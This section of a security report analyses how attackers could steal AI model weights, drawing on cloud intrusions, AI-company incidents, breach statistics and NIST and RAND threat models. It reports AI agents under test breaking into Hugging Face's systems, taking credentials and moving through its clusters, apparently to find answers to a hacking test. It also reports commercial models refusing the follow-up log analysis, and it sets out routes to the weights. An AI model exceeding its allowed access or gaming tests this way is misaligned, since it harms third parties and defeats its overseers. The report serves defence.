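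Automatically replacing signing keys is the more certain remedy for intrusions like Storm-0558's, since it works however the thief got the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests replacing keys monthly, for example. A thief would then have weeks to use a stolen key, whereas the key Storm-0558 used was still valid seven years after Microsoft created it.

Google had gone further after a Chinese group broke into it in 2009. It now relies as far as possible on *stateful tokens*, which it records in a database when it issues them and looks up when somebody presents them. A forged token has no record, so with this check at Exchange Online, Storm-0558 would have failed at the first mailbox, even with a valid key and the flaw that let consumer keys open business mail. The check does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login system, so those services would still need keys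 that expire quickly.

Another measure ties a token to one session or request, so that a copy is useless anywhere else. Amazon's cloud, for example, has customers sign each request, and the signature authorizes only that action. This might have hindered Storm-0558 in 2021, when it reused the engineer's token. But the group already controlled the engineer's laptop and could perhaps have worked from there.

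Under a tier system, administrators have separate accounts for office work, for servers and for the identity system. They manage the most sensitive tier only from dedicated workstations without email or web browsing. An account from a high tier never logs in to a machine in a lower one, where an intruder might capture its password. In the Midnight Blizzard case, the intruders used an application to cross from the test tenant to the corporate environment, so rules that covered only people and their computers would not have stopped them. Microsoft would have had to put any application able to grant access to executives' mail in a high tier, even if it was meant for testing.

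Requiring a second proof of identity would probably have blocked step 1, and Microsoft says its current rules would require one for such an account. But a group prepared to increase its password guessing tenfold might well have found another way in. Removing the application's elevated access would have contained the group whichever test account's password it guessed. Microsoft advises reviewing the permissions of all applications and, where a program must read mail, limiting it to particular mailboxes.

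Cleaning up old accounts and keys takes sustained work. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credits Microsoft in his post *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. He wrote only weeks after the review, so his assessment is better evidence of the company's intentions than of results.

Opening vendor access per task means keeping the vendor's account disabled until the customer's staff enable it for a particular job, then disabling it again a few hours later. This would not have helped in the two Microsoft cases, where the intruders did not use a vendor's login to a customer. It is much better suited to the Silk Typhoon intrusions and the IT provider's stolen account in CISA's case, because a stolen login would have worked only while a job was open, and any attempt to use it at other times would have been a clear warning.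 Customers of products that need a permanent connection, as Drift did, cannot use this method. They can only limit what the connection can read and cancel it when they stop using the product.

### Weights on rented machines

An AI developer that runs its software on a cloud company's servers gives that vendor unusually deep access. The cloud company owns the management console, and its administrators control the *host*, which is the physical server and the software that divides it into virtual machines. Unless special hardware prevents it, someone with full control of the host can copy a virtual machine's disk, as the Brickstorm group did through vCenter, and can also read its memory.

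The developer can make Midnight Blizzard's route much harder by removing old test accounts, restricting its applications and requiring a second proof of identity. These controls would not stop an intruder who has stolen a cloud administrator's account and can operate the host, or one who has the cloud company's signing key and could pose as one of the developer's own administrators.

Encrypting the stored weights may not help against a forged token either. If the storage service and the service that holds the decryption keys both accept the same cloud login, an intruder posing as the right administrator can take the file from one and use the other to decrypt it. The decryption key therefore needs protection that does not depend on the cloud company's logins. The developer could keep the key in its own hardware security module and release it only after *attestation*, in which a server's hardware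 signs a statement of which software the server is running.

Once the server has the decryption key, confidential computing can shield the weights from the host's administrators only as well as the chip's protections hold. Without confidential computing, the developer has to rely on the cloud company's controls over its staff. A contract can require the company to deny administrators access by default, grant it only for an approved job, and log what they do.

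The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, give customers these logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. The average Brickstorm intrusion lasted longer than that, so a developer would benefit from keeping its own copies for longer. The board also recommends keeping records of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Such records might have shown how intruders obtained Microsoft's signing key, which Microsoft could not determine.

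Logs helped the State Department because its analysts knew which applications normally opened its mailboxes. A developer could write a similar rule for its weight store, which far fewer programs should need to read. The rule would catch an unfamiliar program using a forged token. It would probably miss a cloud administrator who copied the weights from the host's memory, since that would not involve a request to the weight store.

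## Case reports: security incidents at AI companies

Few break-ins or leaks at AI companies are publicly known. In the two best-known cases where weights leaked and could not be recovered, people authorized to hold the weights passed them on, so no break-in was needed.

| Incident | Way in | What outsiders obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | An employee | Documents on AI chips and data center software |
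| OpenAI's internal messages, early 2023 | Not public | Employees' discussions of model design |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Someone with access to the weights | The weights |
| A Mistral model, January 2024 | A customer's employee | A compressed copy of the weights |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A tampered software library | Company data, including details of Anthropic's practices |
| OpenAI's app signing, March 2026 | A tampered software library | Probably nothing, according to OpenAI |
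| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors at vendors | Use of Mythos Preview and other models |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An uploaded dataset | Credentials, internal clusters and five customer datasets |

### Leaks by authorized recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

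In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong, unannounced model to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. The head of the French developer Mistral then explained that it was an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer recognize its own file but does not stop anyone from running it. It was also *quantized*, meaning it used fewer bits per parameter. At four bits, a 70-billion-parameter model like this one takes up about 35 gigabytes instead of 140 and fits on a cheap memory stick.

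Encrypted storage and segmentation would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients needed readable weights to do their work. A developer that installs a model at a customer's site depends on the customer's security and the honesty of its staff. But both developers had chosen to share these models outside the company, so the leaks are weak evidence about models that a lab keeps on its own machines.

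### Stolen research

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

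That judgment was about who the hacker was, and the stolen discussions would have been just as useful to a state. Internal messages can also help an intruder get into other systems. Midnight Blizzard used secrets from Microsoft's email to attack other systems, and employees paste passwords and server addresses into chat channels as readily as into email.

The closest public case to state theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage for the benefit of China and of stealing trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centers. Prosecutors said he pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. A limit on outgoing traffic would not have caught this, because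 documents are far smaller than a weight file. The case did not involve model weights, and neither did the accusations that three US agencies made against Chinese firms in September 2026, which were about distillation.

### Tampered software libraries

AI developers build their products partly from free software libraries that volunteers maintain, and their systems download new versions automatically. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account can therefore get code into many companies at once.

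In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call AI models from different companies. Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A week later, somebody tampered with axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to fetch data from the web. Google attributed this attack to a North Korean group that mostly steals money. OpenAI disclosed in April that an automated job used in signing its Mac apps had downloaded and run the malicious version.

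The job had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI, which attackers could have used to pass off their own program as an OpenAI app. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The malicious versions of axios were available for only a few hours, so a rule to wait several days before accepting any new release would have kept them out. The rule also delays security fixes, so a company that adopts it needs a quick way to make exceptions.

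A job that signs desktop apps doesn't need access to the weights. Libraries on the servers that load a model pose a greater risk, because tampered code there could read the weights from memory.

### Contractors with an API key

Developers hire data-labeling vendors whose workers write and rate answers for training. Some of these workers need to try unreleased models, so developers have to let outsiders use their serving systems.

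In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case, drawing on the Risk Report that Anthropic published on August 14. The contractors used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks.

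The key let the contractors send requests to the models, so Anthropic could end their access by blocking the key. If they had copied the weights instead, a response 90 minutes after the tip would have come weeks too late. Anthropic's monitoring had not flagged the access before the tip.

In the same month, Bloomberg reported that members of an online forum were using Mythos Preview without permission. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. The Bloomberg and Risk Report accounts may describe the same incident, since the dates fit, but Bloomberg's involves a guessed location and the Risk Report's involves a flaw that yielded a key.

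If Bloomberg's account is right, a theft from one vendor helped outsiders misuse another vendor's access. A hard-to-guess location is a poor defense because it fails as soon as someone reveals it. The service also has to check whether each account is authorized to use the model it requests.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons for all traffic on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The setting also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

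The filters do not protect the weights, but the missing logs are a bad sign for any defense that relies on monitoring. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. A company can log every request to its main service and still miss an intruder who arrives through a platform it hadn't considered a risk. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about.

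### A weekend inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing moved through Hugging Face's internal systems for several days. The intruders were not state actors, but their route is still informative because any intruder's lateral movement depends on the credentials and connections available in the network.

The attack entered through Hugging Face's dataset processing, in which its servers open files that users upload. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in this processing to run code on one of the servers. A developer that lets customers upload documents to a chatbot, or training data to customize a model, also has to process untrusted files.

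The processing program held secrets and tokens for other systems, which an intruder could use to move further. The agents also gained control of the server it ran on and collected logins for the company's cloud and its *clusters*, groups of servers that one scheduling system manages as a pool. Over a weekend they moved into several internal clusters. The company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), adds that the agents then moved into the internal network and the systems that hold source code.

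If the program that opened outsiders' files had held only the credentials it needed and had run on servers with no network route to the rest of the company, the machine the agents controlled would have been of little use to them. The web server in CISA's seventeen-month case also handled input from outsiders and had more access than it needed.

The agents were apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and no problems in the software it publishes.

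The defenses don't account for all of that restraint. The agents reached the source code systems and held several service credentials, and their goals shaped what they took. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, relays a Hugging Face employee's observation that the agents made every destructive call to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder looking for customers' private models might have tried different machines and might have got in.

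Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself by connecting several security alerts, which it uses language models to sort through. The company then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on which programs can run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

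These intruders were unusually noisy. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most failed. The Brickstorm group used valid logins, which left few failures to notice, so a system that caught the agents within days might miss a patient human team. Failures did little to slow the agents, however. Forlini reports Hugging Face's warning that agents greatly increase the number of routes an attacker can try and the speed at which it can replace a failed one. Attackers who use agents are therefore more likely to find a forgotten connection between two systems.

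The agents sent the results of their commands out through Hugging Face's API and through datasets they had created for the purpose. Hugging Face handles such traffic routinely, so blocking unfamiliar destinations would not have stopped it.

Much of what the company knows comes from logs it recovered from the outside machine the agents worked from. Investigators of state intrusions can seldom count on having such logs. Even in this case, Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing was taken.

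Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in those logs to an outside provider. An AI developer can use its own models for this work if the intruder does not control the systems that run them.

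### Who found out, and who told

Five of the eight incidents in the table came through customers, suppliers, contractors or outside researchers. That is consistent with the vendor intrusions at other kinds of company, but the proportion means little because there are only eight cases and companies may find it easier to disclose incidents that began with someone else's mistake.

Companies have mostly chosen whether and when to disclose intrusions. Hugging Face published its first account three days after the attack ended. OpenAI, under no obligation to report its 2023 intrusion, decided it didn't matter enough to announce because it involved no customer data. A newspaper revealed it more than a year later.

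Weight theft is easy to miss because the original file stays in place and keeps working. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were discovered because someone posted the files publicly. A state would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

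## Incident statistics: how intrusions begin and how long they last

Several security companies publish counts of the break-ins they learn about. Two of the largest recent collections are Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). In June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) released figures for technology companies alone. According to TechInformed, these figures cover makers of software, computer hardware and chips, as well as IT service firms.

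| Publisher | Period | Size | How a case enters the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | January to December 2025 | Over 500,000 hours of investigation | Mandiant investigated it |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | Over 31,000 incidents, of which over 22,000 were confirmed data breaches | Verizon or one of almost 100 contributors recorded it, or it became public |
| CrowdStrike | April 2025 to March 2026 | More than 280 named groups tracked | CrowdStrike's analysts observed it |

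None of these is a random sample of companies. Mandiant mostly sees victims who noticed an intrusion, or were told about it, and then hired help. Verizon's contributors include incident response firms, police forces and cyber insurers, and this year it also collected cases in bulk from publicized extortion and espionage campaigns. Verizon warns that ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, sometimes invent the victims they advertise, so some of the breaches it counts may never have happened.

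All three publishers sell security services, which is a better reason to be cautious about their advice than about their counts. Mandiant advises readers to adopt an AI security framework from its parent company, Google. Verizon suggests that owners of outdated cellular modems look at 5G network slicing, which is close to its main business.

### How intruders get in

Intruders most often get in by exploiting software flaws. This was the entry route in 32% of the intrusions where Mandiant could identify one, and in 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew it. Mandiant's figure excludes cases where the logs from the time of entry no longer existed, as in most of the Brickstorm intrusions, so it probably underrepresents the most patient intruders.

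The picture is very different in the cloud, where many AI developers run their models. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives Mandiant's figures for both:

| First step | All intrusions | Cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing (tricking someone over the phone) | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |

In over half of the cloud cases, attackers got in by deceiving people or using stolen logins. Another 17% began with a compromised third party and 14% with an insider. A developer that moves its weights to a cloud company therefore needs to look more closely at who can log in and at what its help desk will do for a caller who sounds legitimate.

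Intruders also use stolen logins after entry. Verizon found that stolen logins were the first step in 13% of breaches but were used at some point in 39%. The 13% figure was down from 22% a year earlier, partly because Verizon began counting elaborate deceptions as a separate route. Without that change, it would have been 16%.

Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 30%. Verizon counts a breach in this category if it involves a flaw or backdoor in a vendor's product, a vendor that stores the victim's data, or a vendor with a connection into the victim's network. A breach that exploits a flaw in a purchased firewall therefore counts under both third parties and exploited flaws, so the two percentages can't be added. The 48% figure also doesn't measure how often intruders arrive through a contractor's account.

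State espionage relies on exploited flaws much more than crime does. DomainTools (2025) reports from the previous edition of Verizon's study that exploitation opened about 70% of espionage breaches, compared with 20% of all breaches. Espionage made up 17% of the total. If these percentages share a base, the rate for everything else was

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.17 \times 0.70}{0.83} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%. Exploitation was then roughly seven times as common in espionage as in other breaches, a difference that the overall average hides.

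The same edition found that edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of exploitation cases, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ASIS International. Since 20% of breaches began with exploitation, attacks on these devices started only about 4% of all breaches. The share should be higher among espionage cases if spies who exploit flaws target edge devices as often as other attackers do. They may well target them more often, since *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that deliberately pick VPNs and routers because these usually lack detection software.

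### Patching against exploitation

CISA keeps a public catalog of flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with these flaws. The organizations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The median number of listed flaws an organization had to fix also rose, from 11 to 16.

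Owners did somewhat better with edge devices. According to ASIS International's account of the previous edition of Verizon's report, they fully fixed about 54% of edge device flaws, but the median time to fix one was still 32 days.

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than organizations patch them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the average time from the release of a fix to the first exploitation of the flaw, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and about minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the fix was released. In 2025, an organization that installed every update on release day would still have been about a week late on average, and one that took 43 days would have been exposed for about seven weeks.

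That sum is only approximate because Google's figure is a mean, which a few long-hidden flaws can pull down, while Verizon's is a median. Verizon also counts from when a scanner detects the flaw in an organization's systems, which may be some time after the manufacturer released the fix.

Quick patching still keeps out attackers, including spies, who exploit a flaw only after its fix is released. Help Net Security reports that several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited a flaw in SAP's business software after SAP had fixed it in April 2025. Attackers also keep using older flaws for years. Verizon found that 80% of the listed flaws that attackers exploited almost every day dated from before 2024.

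There seems to be a limit to how fast organizations can patch. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of the listed flaws were still open, regardless of the year or the maturity of the organization's process. The paper also predicts that AI-assisted research will produce many more patches, and advises organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet. For an AI developer, this is probably a better investment than trying to patch faster, because an unpatched flaw is much harder to exploit on a device that strangers cannot reach.

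### Discovery

*Dwell time* is the time between an intruder's entry and the victim's discovery of it. In Mandiant's 2025 cases the median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired for remote jobs under false identities.

Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show the entry in at least half of the espionage cases.

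Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. An outside organization notified them in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, attackers notified the victim 44% of the time, because they have to make contact to demand a ransom. Help Net Security puts ransomware at 13% of the investigations. Without those cases, victims found about 54% of intrusions themselves, outside organizations reported about 37%, and attackers disclosed about 10%. Spies don't notify their victims, so an AI developer is unlikely to learn of a state intrusion from the attacker.

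Victims who discovered an intrusion themselves took a median of about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. Nine days is respectable for a company trying to limit ransomware damage, but too slow to protect model weights if the intruder can finish copying them within a week.

### Why the known cases look short

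Like the case reports, these medians cover only intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies. At 40 of them the intruders are loud and stay for 10 days, and at the other 60 they are quiet and stay for 300 days. Defenders discover 90% of the loud intrusions but only 20% of the quiet ones.

| Intrusions counted | Loud (10 days) | Quiet (300 days) | Median stay |
|---|---|---|---|
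| All 100 | 40 | 60 | 300 days |
| Those that defenders discover | 36 | 12 | 10 days |
| Those they would discover if they found 80% of the quiet ones | 36 | 48 | 300 days |

A study of the known cases would report a median stay of 10 days, even though the typical intruder stayed for 300. As the last row shows, if defenders get much better at finding quiet intruders, the reported median rises to 300 days and security appears to have become worse.

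The increase in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days in Mandiant's data is hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. There may have been more of these intrusions in 2025, or investigators may have found a larger share of them. The long-term decline is ambiguous too. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, and some of the drop since then probably reflects the growth of ransomware, because attackers reveal the intrusion when they demand a ransom.

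Analyzing espionage cases separately removes only part of this bias, because careless spies are easier to catch than careful ones. The 122-day median is therefore best treated as a rough lower bound for groups that would try to steal model weights.

### Twenty-two seconds

In Mandiant's data, the median time between a break-in and the hand-off of access to another criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The figure doesn't measure the speed of lateral movement, because the second group may not use the tools until later and nobody has necessarily moved to another machine. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations.

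Help Net Security describes one case in which the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection, so it could not have moved to another machine by hand any sooner. In CISA's seventeen-month case, the intruder reached a second machine on the day of entry. Two cases do not establish a typical time, but in both, a defender who investigated minor alerts once a day could have been too late to confine the intruder to the first machine.

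Mandiant recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent for this reason. It does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI, but its sample ends half a year before AI agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Intruders who use such agents may leave defenders less time than the 2025 cases suggest.

### How an AI developer differs from the average victim

The typical victim in these collections was attacked by criminals. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and state-affiliated attackers in close to 15%. But attackers' motives depend heavily on what the victim has. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that espionage was a motive in 21% of breaches at educational institutions and 15% at manufacturers, compared with 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. AI developers, like universities and manufacturers, have research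 worth stealing, so espionage is likely to motivate a much larger share of breaches at AI developers than at banks.

CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to groups linked to China. It also says that one North Korean group, Famous Chollima, accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person operates the victim's systems directly. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they must be shares of different totals. CrowdStrike presents the China-linked intrusions as an effort to steal AI capabilities, but the 58% figure shows only who the intruders were, and many technology companies do not develop AI models.

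Famous Chollima gets into companies by having its members hired as remote IT staff. Patching and firewalls don't stop an employee with a valid account. A developer can check identities more carefully when hiring, but it should also assume a few impostors will pass and ensure that ordinary IT jobs don't include access to the weights.

State groups also use simple methods on a large scale. CrowdStrike reports that a Chinese group it calls Murky Panda tried common passwords at many organizations and affected more than 340 in the United States. Basic measures, such as multifactor authentication on every account, are therefore worth having even against states. Unlike a criminal, who can fail at one company and make money from another, a state that wants a particular model has to keep trying the few companies that have it.

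These statistics give developers a reason to prioritize spending on measures that work after the first break-in. Exploitation often starts before a fix exists, so faster patching cannot close the main route that spies use. Because half of the known espionage cases lasted more than four months, a developer also needs alarms on the weight store itself and cannot rely on noticing the intruder somewhere else first.

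Vendors are slow to fix security weaknesses. Only 23% of the third-party organizations in Verizon's data had fully corrected missing or faulty multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. They took about a month to fix half of these problems, and almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. A developer can't do much to speed this up, but it can require multi-factor authentication on its own systems and control what each vendor's account can do there.

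## Threat analyses and expert estimates: routes to the weights

Incident statistics describe how intrusions start and when victims discover them. They don't show how an intruder gets from a first foothold in an AI data center to the weights, because nobody has published a record of a state intruder doing so. Analysts have instead studied how these data centers work and asked experts what different attackers could do.

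### From an administrator's account to the weights

Guo and Tomlinson describe the main threats once an intruder has stolen an administrator's account, as the Brickstorm group did. Their NIST draft, which was open to public comment until September 25, 2026, arranges its recommendations by theme rather than by route, so the table's pairing of routes with measures is partly an inference. The table also draws on measures from RAND.

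| Route | What the intruder could do | Barrier | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Read the weight file, a backup or a saved training state | Few copies, separately held keys, approval by a second person | Copies that nobody remembers |
| Cluster scheduler | Start a program on a server that can load the weights | A list of approved programs, human approval of critical changes | Flaws in approved programs |
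| A serving machine's memory | Read the weights while the model runs | Confidential computing | Depends on the chip's protections |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Restart a server and replace its firmware | A separate management network, narrow permissions | Administrators who need this access |
| Firmware | Run code beneath the operating system | Hardware that checks startup code | Components that the check leaves out |
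| Neighboring tenant | Read leftovers from shared hardware | Clearing memory, or not sharing machines | Indirect leaks through shared hardware |

Stored copies are the most direct route because the storage system is built to deliver very large files quickly to many machines. An intruder with an account that can read and decrypt the file doesn't need a software flaw. Training also creates many copies because it regularly saves *checkpoints*, snapshots of the model from which training can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint may be almost as valuable as the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the failure to define weights and checkpoints as critical data among the gaps in existing standards. A data center could therefore pass an audit even if it guarded its checkpoints less carefully than its customer records.

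Scheduling software such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns programs to servers. An intruder who controls it may be able to start a program with the same storage access as the real serving program, and the request for the weights would come from an expected machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could exploit the interfaces of such software to intercept training data or alter weights. They recommend human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. RAND adds a strict list of permitted applications at SL4. Hugging Face tightened its own restrictions on permitted programs only after the agents had moved through its clusters.

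An intruder could also target a machine that is already running the model. Many programs in an AI data center run in *containers*, which isolate them from other programs on the same server, and a program that breaks out of its container may be able to read the server's memory. A frontier model usually occupies several accelerators, so the intruder might have to collect it in pieces. The networks between accelerators would make this easier because they let one machine read another's memory without involving its operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that these networks have no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules. Firewall segmentation therefore does not extend to them.

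Many security programs can't monitor BMCs. Researchers have found BMCs that leaked credentials, accepted remote commands through insecure interfaces or gave attackers a way into the server itself. Guo and Tomlinson call firmware threats among the most significant for AI data centers, but recommend no measure specifically for BMCs. The edge device advisories recommend a separate management network, which keeps ordinary users away from BMCs but may not stop this intruder, whose stolen account could already have access to that network. Narrow permissions would help more, because someone who manages the scheduler seldom needs to replace a server's firmware.

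An intruder who controls a BMC can alter the code that starts the server. The change survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk, so a developer that rebuilds its servers after an intrusion may leave the intruder in place. A customer who rents a whole physical server may be able to make the same change. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a *hardware root of trust*, an unalterable component that verifies startup software before it runs. But network cards, accelerators and storage controllers also have firmware, which this component doesn't protect unless its checks cover it.

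A neighboring tenant, another customer of the same data center, starts without an administrator's account. Operators divide accelerators among customers to keep them busy, and if nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. An intruder who controls the scheduler could deliberately place a job beside the model. RAND calls for dedicated devices for stored weights from SL3 upward. Extending that rule to the serving machines would keep other customers off them, but would also leave some expensive hardware idle.

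Lava Labs' list of ten AI data center risks, reported by SecurityWeek, begins with firmware, networks, tenant isolation and the management plane. Lava Labs points out that systems designed for trusted operators now serve unrelated customers. The list's overlap with the NIST draft makes it less likely that either analysis omits an obvious route, but neither estimates an attacker's odds of success.

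Guo and Tomlinson's general defense against stolen accounts is *zero trust*, in which every request needs authentication and authorization, wherever it comes from. They write that this prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model. That is too optimistic if the attacker has compromised the identity system or an account that is allowed to read the weights, because the attacker's requests will pass every check. Zero trust protects the weights from such an attacker only if no single account has enough permissions to take them.

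### Sabotage and disruption

Stealing a model requires reading its weights and getting terabytes of data out of the building. Sabotage only requires changing the weights, and interrupting the service may not require touching them at all, so limits on outgoing data don't protect against either. RAND left both out of its study, so a developer that reaches one of RAND's security levels has not necessarily protected its models against tampering or outages.

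Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed an accelerator's memory and substantially reduced a model's accuracy. An intruder with an administrator's account could more simply change the stored weight file. The developer can detect this by comparing the file's hash with a value kept elsewhere, but the comparison will miss changes made in memory after the file is loaded. Sabotage can also look like a hardware fault, since defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without any error message. Google uses software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to deal with defective chips, and these measures should also catch some deliberate tampering.

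Attackers can slow a service down by sending requests that take an unusual amount of computation, or stop it by attacking the power and cooling. Training is vulnerable because one failed machine can halt a run that takes weeks. Hardware in the largest AI data centers fails every day, sometimes every hour, so an attacker's interference may not stand out. Rate limits help against the demanding requests, and frequent checkpoints reduce the loss when a run stops. But every checkpoint is another copy of the weights, so developers have to guard and delete checkpoints as carefully as the final file.

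### What RAND asked its experts

RAND based its 2024 study mainly on interviews with 32 experts, although its conclusion gives the number as 31.

| Background | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Senior security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security personnel specializing in information security | 6 |
| Information security industry | 6 |
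| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations | 4 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

More than half of the experts worked or had worked at frontier AI developers. Only six came from the part of government most likely to know about undisclosed state operations.

The RAND study describes 38 *attack vectors*, methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from exploiting old software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack of that kind, if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to nonpublic cases.

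The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. RAND showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held in-person workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The final scores are RAND's rounded judgment of where the experts' opinions centered. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

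These are RAND's scores for the vectors closest to the routes and cases discussed so far:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
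| Expanding access after entry | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws in machine learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing secrets that undermine a login system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

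Expanding access after entry already scores 5 for crime syndicates and insiders, so the experts evidently expected very little resistance to lateral movement at an ordinary company. Isolation makes a much larger difference. A standard state operation has a 20% to 40% chance of reaching a disconnected network, but an over 80% chance of succeeding with most of the other digital methods in the table.

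Nine of the 38 vectors have the lowest score for every attacker up to OC3 but a higher score for at least one class of state operation, though the number given in RAND's text is eight. Four of the nine involve physical access, from evading door controls to military takeover, and two involve placing people in an organization or pressuring it. A developer that prepares only for better hackers would miss much of what distinguishes a state from a criminal group.

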